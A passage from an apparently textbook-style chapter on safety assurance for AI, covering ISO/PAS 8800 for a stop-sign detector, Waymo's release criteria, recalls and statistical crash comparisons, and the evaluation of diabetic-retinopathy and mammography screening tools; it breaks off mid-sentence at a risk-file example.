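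ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. Developers must trace each requirement for the AI system to a safety requirement for the vehicle or to a known weakness. They must test the learned components alone and as part of the whole system, against pass/fail criteria. If the system meets its requirements only in some conditions, they must tell the people responsible for the rest of the vehicle, who can then add another sensor or restrict its use.

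In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through an example for BSI, the British standards body, in which a car has to recognise stop signs. The analysis of the vehicle produces three requirements for the detector: it must find a sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, it must rarely report a sign that does not exist, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Paterson and colleagues give a version in which false reports must stay below 1% of images. At ten images per second, that could still mean a false report every ten seconds, so the car must not stop based on a single image.

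Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score also measures the accuracy of the boxes, but it has the same weakness as the F1 score, because a drop in false reports can offset a rise in missed signs. Hawkins says developers must show that meeting the threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

The data present a similar problem of scale. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign from German roads, although the car is meant for Britain, so the team has to remove signs that do not apply there. The detector must also work across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of daylight, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Some of these cannot occur, but one image of each kind of sign in every combination would require more than 74,000 images. The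 team fills some of the gaps with artificial fog, rain and glare, and then has to show that these resemble real fog, rain and glare.

People who did not develop the model create the verification set. They add difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, so the results would need reweighting to give a failure rate for ordinary driving.

The testers test fog separately, adding more and more artificial haze to the images until the score falls below 0.90, which happens at a haze level of about 0.5 on the test's own scale. The detector is required to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, so the team still has to work out how far a driver can see at level 0.5 and how well people recognise stop signs at that distance. Hawkins suggests that if the detector is worse, the team could renegotiate the requirement so that the car has to operate only up to a certain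 level of fog.

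## Driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis carry passengers without an operator on board to catch driving mistakes, which was the job of Uber's operator in Tempe. Waymo, the self-driving company of Google's parent Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Remote staff can respond when a car requests guidance, but the car drives itself. Each new version of the software therefore has to be safe enough before it is used to carry passengers.

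*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, explains how the company makes that decision. The industry's standards define safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", which means that the residual risk of a release is acceptable.

### Twelve criteria for one release

Waymo reviews each candidate release against twelve criteria, which fall into five groups by the evidence they use:

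| Main evidence | Criteria | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Causes of each hazard, including foreseeable misuse; possible attacks; whether every requirement has passed its tests |
| Simulated conflicts | Collision avoidance testing; high-severity assessment | Responses to other people's dangerous moves; situations likely to cause serious injury |
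| Predicted rates | Predicted collision risk; impeded progress; interactions with vulnerable road users | Collisions per million miles; bad stops and stranded cars; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| Road rules | Rules of the road compliance | Scores in groups of scenarios; violations per mile or per encounter |
| Field monitoring and known faults | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | The worst plausible result of each bug; risks still open; new dangers that appear in service |

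The groups overlap. The review of vulnerable road users, for example, draws on results from all the other criteria.

The predicted collision rate combines real collisions with simulated ones. If a test driver braked to avoid a cyclist, engineers can rerun the scene in simulation without the driver's intervention and see whether the taxi would have hit the cyclist. They break the resulting rate down by severity, compare it with an adjusted rate for human drivers, and check whether the new release does worse than the last one.

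The criterion on impeded progress limits needless stops, because a car that halts on a fast road can cause a crash. This goal can conflict with another safety goal, because pressure to avoid obstructing other people can lead a car to move when it should stay still. This conflict contributed to Waymo's trouble with school buses.

### Combining the results by judgement

Pai could add up the branches of the runway-sign fault tree because each branch had a probability. Waymo's results, however, come in different units, such as collisions per million miles, scores against a model driver and the number of unresolved problems. Some criteria measure whether engineers have completed a process, which doesn't directly measure how the car drives. A single near miss may also count under several criteria, so adding the results would count it more than once. Favarò and colleagues conclude that nobody can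 currently calculate a single total for the risk.

People weigh the results of the different methods. Each method has an owner, who proposes its target and writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The company sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation starts, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit a disappointing result. No criterion can formally block a release on its own, although single events have blocked some deployments and restricted others.

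The drawback of this flexibility is that a board could excuse a poor score on road rules because the crash rate is excellent. At Waymo, a team separate from the people who own the methods writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but all of them work inside the company.

Waymo asks sensible questions before a release, but the paper doesn't give the thresholds that the answers must meet, so outsiders cannot check the decision either. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, and they refer readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of its targets.

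### Limits on mileage, place and rollout

The board also decides where, how fast and how widely a release may spread. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog from the operational design domain, install the software on a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's total mileage, and divide that mileage among cities. Two cities can fall within the same operational design domain and still differ in risk, for instance because one has heavier rain.

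A mileage cap works through simple multiplication:

Expected number of harmful events = rate per mile × miles driven

Capping the miles driven in the first stage of a rollout limits the harm a wrong safety prediction can do before someone notices. Suppose Waymo predicts one serious crash per 20 million miles, but the true rate is one per 2 million. The expected number of serious crashes would be 0.1 in a first stage of 200,000 miles and ten in a stage of 20 million. The cap doesn't make any single mile safer, so it gives no extra protection to a pedestrian who meets one of the cars.

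A small rollout will also miss most rare faults. If a fault appears once per million miles on average, a stage of 100,000 miles has a 90% chance of missing it.

Waymo also uses such limits after a fault has appeared. In 2026 it recalled its software because a car might slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. The company had no permanent fix ready, so it tightened the weather limits and updated its maps. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) records that all affected vehicles had this interim update by 20 April. The driving software still had the fault, but the cars were less likely to encounter the conditions that exposed it.

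### A test against an attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the collision avoidance test, which checks how the software reacts when someone else does something dangerous. The test compares the software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. No real driver meets that standard all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

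The model's reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent. If another car cuts in abruptly, the model reacts sooner than if the car drifts across gradually. The team fitted a straight line to this relationship, using data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road. Lowering the whole line shortens the model's reaction times and makes the test stricter. Waymo uses a faster model for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. The test simulates braking alone and swerving in each direction, then counts whichever works best, whereas a human would have to choose without knowing the result.

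To build the scenarios, engineers list combinations of road users, movements, road layouts and traffic controls, and remove those that cannot occur in the design domain or cannot lead to a conflict. They then check the list against police crash records, video from ordinary drivers' cars and events from Waymo's own testing. They also add cases for factors such as low sun, steep hills and hidden pedestrians.

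The scenarios must also distinguish a good driver from a worse one. A scenario is of little use for judging the software if even a driver who reacts slowly would avoid a collision, or if the fastest to react could not. The team runs the model at several reaction speeds and uses a statistical test to check whether its failure rate changes with speed of reaction. If the rate barely changes in a group of scenarios, the team adds more scenarios to that group.

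Groups combine a type of conflict with a type of road user. One group, for example, covers vehicles that cut across the taxi's path, whether they are turning or going straight. To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model in every group, and across all vehicle conflicts and all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts. It must match or beat the model on two counts:

- the number of collisions, leaving out those in which another vehicle hits the taxi from behind or while it is stationary
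- the number of events likely to cause serious injury

The second count includes an event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5% in a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Grouping stops good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists. Within a group, however, the software may hit someone the model would have avoided, as long as it avoids someone else the model would have hit. Kusano and colleagues accept this because they consider it impractical to beat the model in every variation of every scenario.

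The attentive model is a demanding standard. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo used the test when preparing its driverless services in San Francisco and Phoenix. Passing the test does not establish a crash rate, because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur on real roads.

The test also leaves out sensor failures and dangers the taxi creates for itself. If a taxi brakes hard to avoid one car and another hits it from behind, the test leaves out that collision too. Other parts of the review have to cover these cases.

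In January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, after the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The test covers this kind of conflict. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

### How far to trust the simulator

Each software candidate has to complete the test within several weeks, which is too little time to stage every scenario on a track. Waymo therefore runs the whole evaluation in simulation, so the accuracy of the results is limited by the accuracy of the simulator.

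Most of the simulations start from real sensor data. Drivers stage a conflict at a safe distance on a closed track, with a mannequin in place of a pedestrian where necessary, and an instrumented car records it. Engineers can then move the other vehicle closer or make it faster in the simulation. Unlike SMIRK's simulated scenes, these simulations preserve much of the noise that affects perception on real roads.

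Waymo checks the simulator by comparing the simulated results with those of the same software on the track. Even many matching results support using the simulator only for conflicts like those on the track.

Some conflicts, such as high-speed crashes or encounters with light rail, are too dangerous or impractical to stage, so Waymo generates the sensor data artificially, imitating the range, field of view and noise of the real sensors. These cases are also the hardest to check against a track test, so the evidence for the simulator is weakest where a collision could do the most damage. Engineers can test parts of the simulation separately, for instance by comparing simulated and real sensor readings of a tram passing at a safe distance, but that would not confirm the simulated outcome of the whole conflict.

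A simulation can also match the outcome of a track test for the wrong reason. If the real car detects a pedestrian late and brakes hard, while the simulated car detects the pedestrian early and brakes gently, both avoid a collision. A good comparison would therefore include detection times, speeds and distances as well as the outcome. Testers would also need to repeat it after a change to the sensors.

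### How many miles would be enough

Driving on real roads avoids the simulator's problems but takes a very long time. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. They used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the rule of three with miles in place of trials:

Miles needed ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

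If a fleet completes those miles without a death, its true fatality rate is below the human rate with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. At the death rate for human drivers, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 2.96, and the chance of no deaths is about 5%.

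But the mileage alone does not complete the demonstration, because the calculation also requires that there were no deaths. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's main comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. The human figure also covers every type of US road, including rural highways, while most of Waymo's driving is in cities.

Even 275 million miles without a death would be weak evidence of a large improvement over human drivers. It would rule out a death rate above the human one, but not a rate just 10% lower. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which is over 30 times Waymo's total.

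### What the crash record supports

Less severe crashes are more common, so they give a clearer answer sooner. Waymo compares its crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |
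| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Among the common types, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell the most, with 15 where human drivers would have had about 404. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%, and the 88 that occurred make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

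Chance is a poor explanation for the difference in serious crashes, even though the driverless taxis had only three. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is less than a sixth of the 58 expected from human drivers. The record is still too short to support a conclusion about deaths alone, because only about three would be expected at the human rate.

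The human benchmark is easier to dispute. Human drivers often do not report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo must report every injury crash to NHTSA. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, its advantage in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

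The comparison also depends on where the taxis drive, because Waymo adjusts each city's human crash rate to give more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. The resulting human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.56, so the gap between its reported reductions, 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, comes mainly from the difference in human crash rates.

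The average human driver is an easier benchmark to beat than a sober, attentive one, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. The right benchmark depends on the question. A taxi that replaces an average driver reduces harm if it drives more safely than average. Someone deciding whether the software is as good as it reasonably could be might prefer to compare it with the NIEON model, which represents a sober, attentive driver.

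These objections cast more doubt on the size of Waymo's advantage than on whether it exists. The advantage in serious injuries would disappear only if the benchmark were too high by a factor of more than six. Waymo publishes the identifiers of the crash reports it used, so other researchers can repeat the work.

The 271.3 million miles were driven by a long series of software releases, and the next release has no driverless miles of its own. Waymo's review uses data from earlier releases only if the data remain relevant to the new release's behaviour. That is sensible, since most of the driving skill probably carries over, but someone has to judge which behaviour has changed. In the summer of 2025, a software update changed, as a side effect, how the cars behaved near school buses.

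### Taxis that passed school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi slowed to 5 miles per hour for such a bus and then drove on before the arm had folded back. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring and later recognised it as the first of a series.

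NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The software already had a feature to keep taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the taxi forward to clear the path. The hazard came from combining the feature with the new prediction method. Each could have been safe on its own, so testing them separately could miss the hazard.

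NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports that a taxi had driven around a stopped school bus. The agency's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), estimated that 2,000 vehicles had the system. Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

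Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more violations in November after the software updates. The district asked Waymo to keep its taxis away from schools when children were arriving or leaving. That would have been a temporary limit on the operational concept, much like the weather limits for flooded roads. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo said it believed its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations.

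A case from 12 January 2026 shows how the same hazard can have another cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo taxi in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered no, and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

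In a fault tree, "taxi passes a stopped school bus" would be the top event. Waymo's recall dealt with one branch, in which the software determines that the taxi is in the way. Another branch is a wrong answer from a remote assistant, which a software fix for the first branch would not prevent. Testers therefore need to count every wrongful passing, whatever its cause, and include the remote assistants in the test. If the target were at most one violation in 1,000 encounters, the rule of three would require about 3,000 encounters without a violation, far more than a few weeks of operation after a repair could provide.

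In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The period before the fix lasted only about two months, and nobody can compare the rates without the number of encounters before and after, so this doesn't show that the fix made things worse or had no effect. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. Even so, the later incidents show that the fix did not remove the hazard.

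### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's taxis also drove into freeway construction zones, and did so again after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, in which taxis drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone.

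Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It said the behaviour could occur because the software failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault because, in both, a rule meant to keep the taxi out of one danger led it into another. The company updated the software, added better information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

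On 5 November, three Waymo taxis entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department's spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment were "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

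Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on 19 November. One covers taxis that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a taxi had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

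Before lifting the ban, the state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A low overall crash rate cannot prove this. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, so the department cannot use the 95% reduction in serious crashes to compare the taxis with human drivers on freeways.

### Good averages and broken rules

Waymo's taxis can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still break a specific safety rule too often. The recalled school-bus behaviour caused no collisions, so it added nothing to the crash table. Suppose the taxis meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and wrongly pass one in 50. Over 271.3 million miles they would commit about 540 violations, and if no child was in the way during any of them, the crash record would be the same as if there had been none.

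Testers should count failures per encounter rather than over the whole time in use, as with a reactor's shutdown system, and Waymo's criterion on road rules allows for that. Favarò and colleagues say a release needs both acceptable overall crash rates and acceptable behaviour in single events. The school-bus and freeway failures are good evidence for their view, but they also show that Waymo's review did not keep these faults off the road.

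Taxis that run the same software can also all make the same mistake, whereas if one person misunderstands a row of cones, other drivers may still understand it. In May, seven of them made the same mistake at the same cones. A yearly average can hide such a cluster, but the construction workers there face all of its risk in one night.

Human drivers' behaviour at school buses matters because safer taxis could replace more dangerous drivers. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human violation rates before it decided on the recall. But a comparison with bad human behaviour is a weak defence once engineers know the cause of a fault and can remove it. The five people who passed the bus in Austin also broke the law, and their doing so doesn't establish an acceptable violation rate for a taxi fleet.

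### What an outside audit covered

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited two of Waymo's programmes. Waymo says the auditors of its safety case programme examined how the company writes claims, finds evidence and manages the whole process. They also interviewed staff to check that people follow the written policies. They found that the programme met an international standard for assurance cases, ISO 15026-2, and followed guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

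The second audit covered remote assistance, including training and daily practice. The auditors watched the operation for several days and found that it followed the consortium's guidance. Waymo states that its cars do not rely solely on what an assistant tells them. Yet in Austin a taxi drove past a bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer, so a single mistake can still create a serious risk in a well-run programme.

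Both audits concern processes. They give outsiders more reason to believe that Waymo follows its own procedures, but Waymo's description of the audits includes no judgement on whether its unpublished thresholds are strict enough or whether a particular release met them.

### The UN rules of 2026

Two international texts from 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, give public authorities a larger part in such decisions. They require the manufacturer of an automated driving system to present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must show that the simulation is credible for that purpose. For a test like Waymo's, the manufacturer would have to justify the artificial scenarios as well as those that start from track recordings.

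After release, the manufacturer must still monitor the system and report safety problems to the authorities. Monitoring can reveal that an assumption in the safety case does not hold, such as the assumption that a new prediction method does not change how the taxis behave near school buses.

The two texts have different legal force. The UN Regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement under which governments approve vehicle types and accept one another's approvals. Each member country can choose whether to apply a particular regulation. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement, which the United States and China have joined even though they are not members of the 1958 one. A government that votes for a global regulation must begin its own process for adopting it, but the regulation binds manufacturers only once it becomes national law.

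US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and the government does not approve each type before sale. The global regulation would therefore apply to Waymo's American taxis only if NHTSA wrote the regulation's requirements into federal rules. For now, Waymo's Safety Board decides when a release is ready. NHTSA can investigate defects, and California can restrict or withdraw the permits Waymo needs to operate there.

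## AI that screens medical images

Unlike an American carmaker, a company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. The evidence it needs depends on whether a doctor reads the image. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reviewing them. Transpara scores mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and points out suspicious areas, but a radiologist still reads every mammogram.

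### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best if it starts before the patient notices symptoms. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, if the photographs are good enough, IDx-DR either reports more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or tells the patient to come back in 12 months.

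In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx's diagnostic software at ten primary care practices in the United States. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected the pictures three times, the staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried again. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software before it began and denied IDx access to the software until the data were final.

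To establish the correct answers, certified photographers took separate images that covered more than twice as much of the retina, along with a scan of its thickness. Expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results. In the end, 819 patients had both a grade and a result from the software:

| Measure | Value the trial had to rule out | Preset goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
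|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | – | – | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

IDx-DR's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease it detected, was 87.2%, so it missed 12.8% of them. Specificity is the share of people without the disease that a test correctly clears. Both results beat their goals, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial is strong evidence that the true sensitivity is above 75% and weaker evidence that it is above 85%. The thresholds reflected regulatory requirements and the expected number of participants, and the paper doesn't derive them from an acceptable number of people losing their sight.

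A nearly identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by beginners and a less selective choice of patients. In the laboratory study, experts had judged the same photographs that the software analysed, so disease outside the photographs could not count as a miss.

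### What the percentages mean for 10,000 patients

To turn these percentages into numbers of people, an analyst needs the disease rate:

Missed cases = patients × disease rate × (1 − sensitivity)

Needless referrals = patients × (1 − disease rate) × (1 − specificity)

About 24% of the patients in the trial had the disease, partly because the team recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar. Among the other 500 patients the rate was 19%. The table shows what to expect if 10,000 patients all get a result, at a rate close to that and at a much lower one:

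| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly referred | 1,744 | 436 |
| Missed | 256 | 64 |
| Needlessly referred | 744 | 884 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 70% | 33% |

Using the same software, a clinic with healthier patients would miss fewer cases, but two out of three of its referrals would be unnecessary.

Missing a patient's disease does more harm than referring a healthy patient. A needless referral takes up the patient's time and causes worry, but the specialist will find no disease and give no treatment. A patient whose disease is missed goes home and does not return for a year, which is why Abràmoff and colleagues call sensitivity a safety criterion.

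Most of the missed patients were not in immediate danger. The software missed 25 of the 198 patients with the disease, but only one of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their vision. If the 2,000 patients in the example had the same mix, about 384 would have vision-threatening disease and the software would miss about ten of them. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 38 people. If the software's sensitivity were at the lower end of the confidence interval, it would miss 53.

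### Rejected images in Thai clinics

Google researchers took a similar tool, with a reported accuracy of over 90%, to Thailand, which had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses were already photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures away, but results could take ten weeks, whereas the software could give a result in ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics to find out how the tool fitted into their work. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, in MIT Technology Review, reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. It accepted only high-quality images, to keep its results accurate, but nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The software also ran on remote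 computers, so slow internet connections caused delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that only ten were screened in the first two hours.

Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses thought these trips were unnecessary because they could see no disease in the images. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the procedure was changed to fix this, so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before anyone had to travel. An accuracy test on stored photographs could not have revealed the problem, because it leaves out the waiting room, the lighting and the journey.

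### One tool, three sensitivities

A rejected image can turn into a missed case, a needless journey or neither, depending on what the clinic does next. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, provide the numbers to work this out for IDx-DR at a German diabetes centre. Of 1,716 patients, 571 got no result. The software rejected the images of 438, and the rest had no images or too few. An ophthalmologist examined everyone and found more than mild retinopathy in 313:

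| How the 571 patients without a result are treated | Cases found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 165 of 183 | 90.2% |
| Counted as missed | 165 of 313 | 52.7% |
| All referred to a specialist | 295 of 313 | 94.2% |

Referring them all is the safest policy, but the centre would send 900 patients to a specialist, 605 of them without referable disease.

The German centre photographed nearly all its patients with the same camera model as the American trial, but its staff used no eye drops, which 24% of the trial's patients had needed. The centre also screened children as young as six, while the American authorisation starts at age 22. These are changes to the operational concept as well as a distribution shift, so the trial's 96.1% rate of usable images does not apply to such a clinic.

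Google's tool has a longer record in India, where it had screened about 600,000 people by the time it was evaluated in 2025. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages, the tool's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It rated the few severe cases it underrated as moderate, which still led to a referral, so all 146 patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy were referred. By the rule of three, the true share of such patients not referred could be as high as about 2%, or some 450 of the 22,200 among everyone screened.

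The software classified 20.9% of the images as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for human graders. The rate of ungradable images was about twice as high for patients over 60 as for younger patients. The sample included only images on which all three graders agreed, which may have excluded some of the hardest cases.

Software can also accept images that are too poor to grade. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a tool at an Indian community health centre that rejected only four of 686 eyes, although human graders found 50 ungradable. The tool detected 78.9% of referable retinopathy but only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that threatens sight. A low rejection rate therefore does not prove that a tool is good, because a patient with an unreadable image may go home with a false all-clear.

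### Mammograms with one reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether the Transpara software could do part of that work. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the software to help find suspicious areas.

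Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. The final results appeared in January 2026, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table adds the detection rates and workload from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel:

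| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some were visible on the mammogram and others grew later. Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they show what happened to women whom screening had cleared.

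The trial had to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was at most 20% higher than with standard reading. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Screening with AI therefore passed narrowly, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12% as a reduction. The 20% margin works like a safety target that would allow up to 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women, and somebody has to judge whether the saving in radiologists' time is worth that risk.

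The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have harmed the woman. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have appeared within two years. The expert panel thinks these were more likely to be cancers caught early than harmless ones, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up could test this.

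Specificity has to be much higher in breast screening than in eye screening because breast cancer is rarer. In MASAI, about 80 women in 10,000 had a cancer found at screening or in the interval after it. A specificity of 98.5% means about 150 needless recalls per 10,000 women. At IDx-DR's specificity of 90.7%, there would be more than 900.

### Why MASAI tested a workflow

The figures in the MASAI table describe the combined performance of Transpara, the radiologists and the rule for sending mammograms to one reader or two, not the accuracy of Transpara alone. A radiologist can find a cancer that the software scored low, or dismiss one that it scored high. A reader who sees a low score may also look less carefully, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road. Testing the software alone on stored mammograms would not measure these effects. The trial included them because it assigned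 women to the two ways of working and then followed what happened to them.

The result therefore does not automatically apply to the same software in a different role. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the software's score was above a set level, the case went to a conference of radiologists even when neither reader had flagged it. A low score could not make either reader less careful, but the software also did not save them any work.

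*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues on similar grounds that methods such as AMLAS, which cover the learned component, do not fully address how clinicians and AI interact. However, testing the whole workflow takes a long time and many participants. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women and about two years of follow-up, and its results still did not establish whether interval cancers had become less common.

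### From trial results to a risk file

Medical device makers collect such results in a risk management file under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that the standard requires manufacturers to document how they identify, evaluate and control risks throughout a product's life, and to tell users about the residual risks. For an eye-screening tool, part of the file might look like this:

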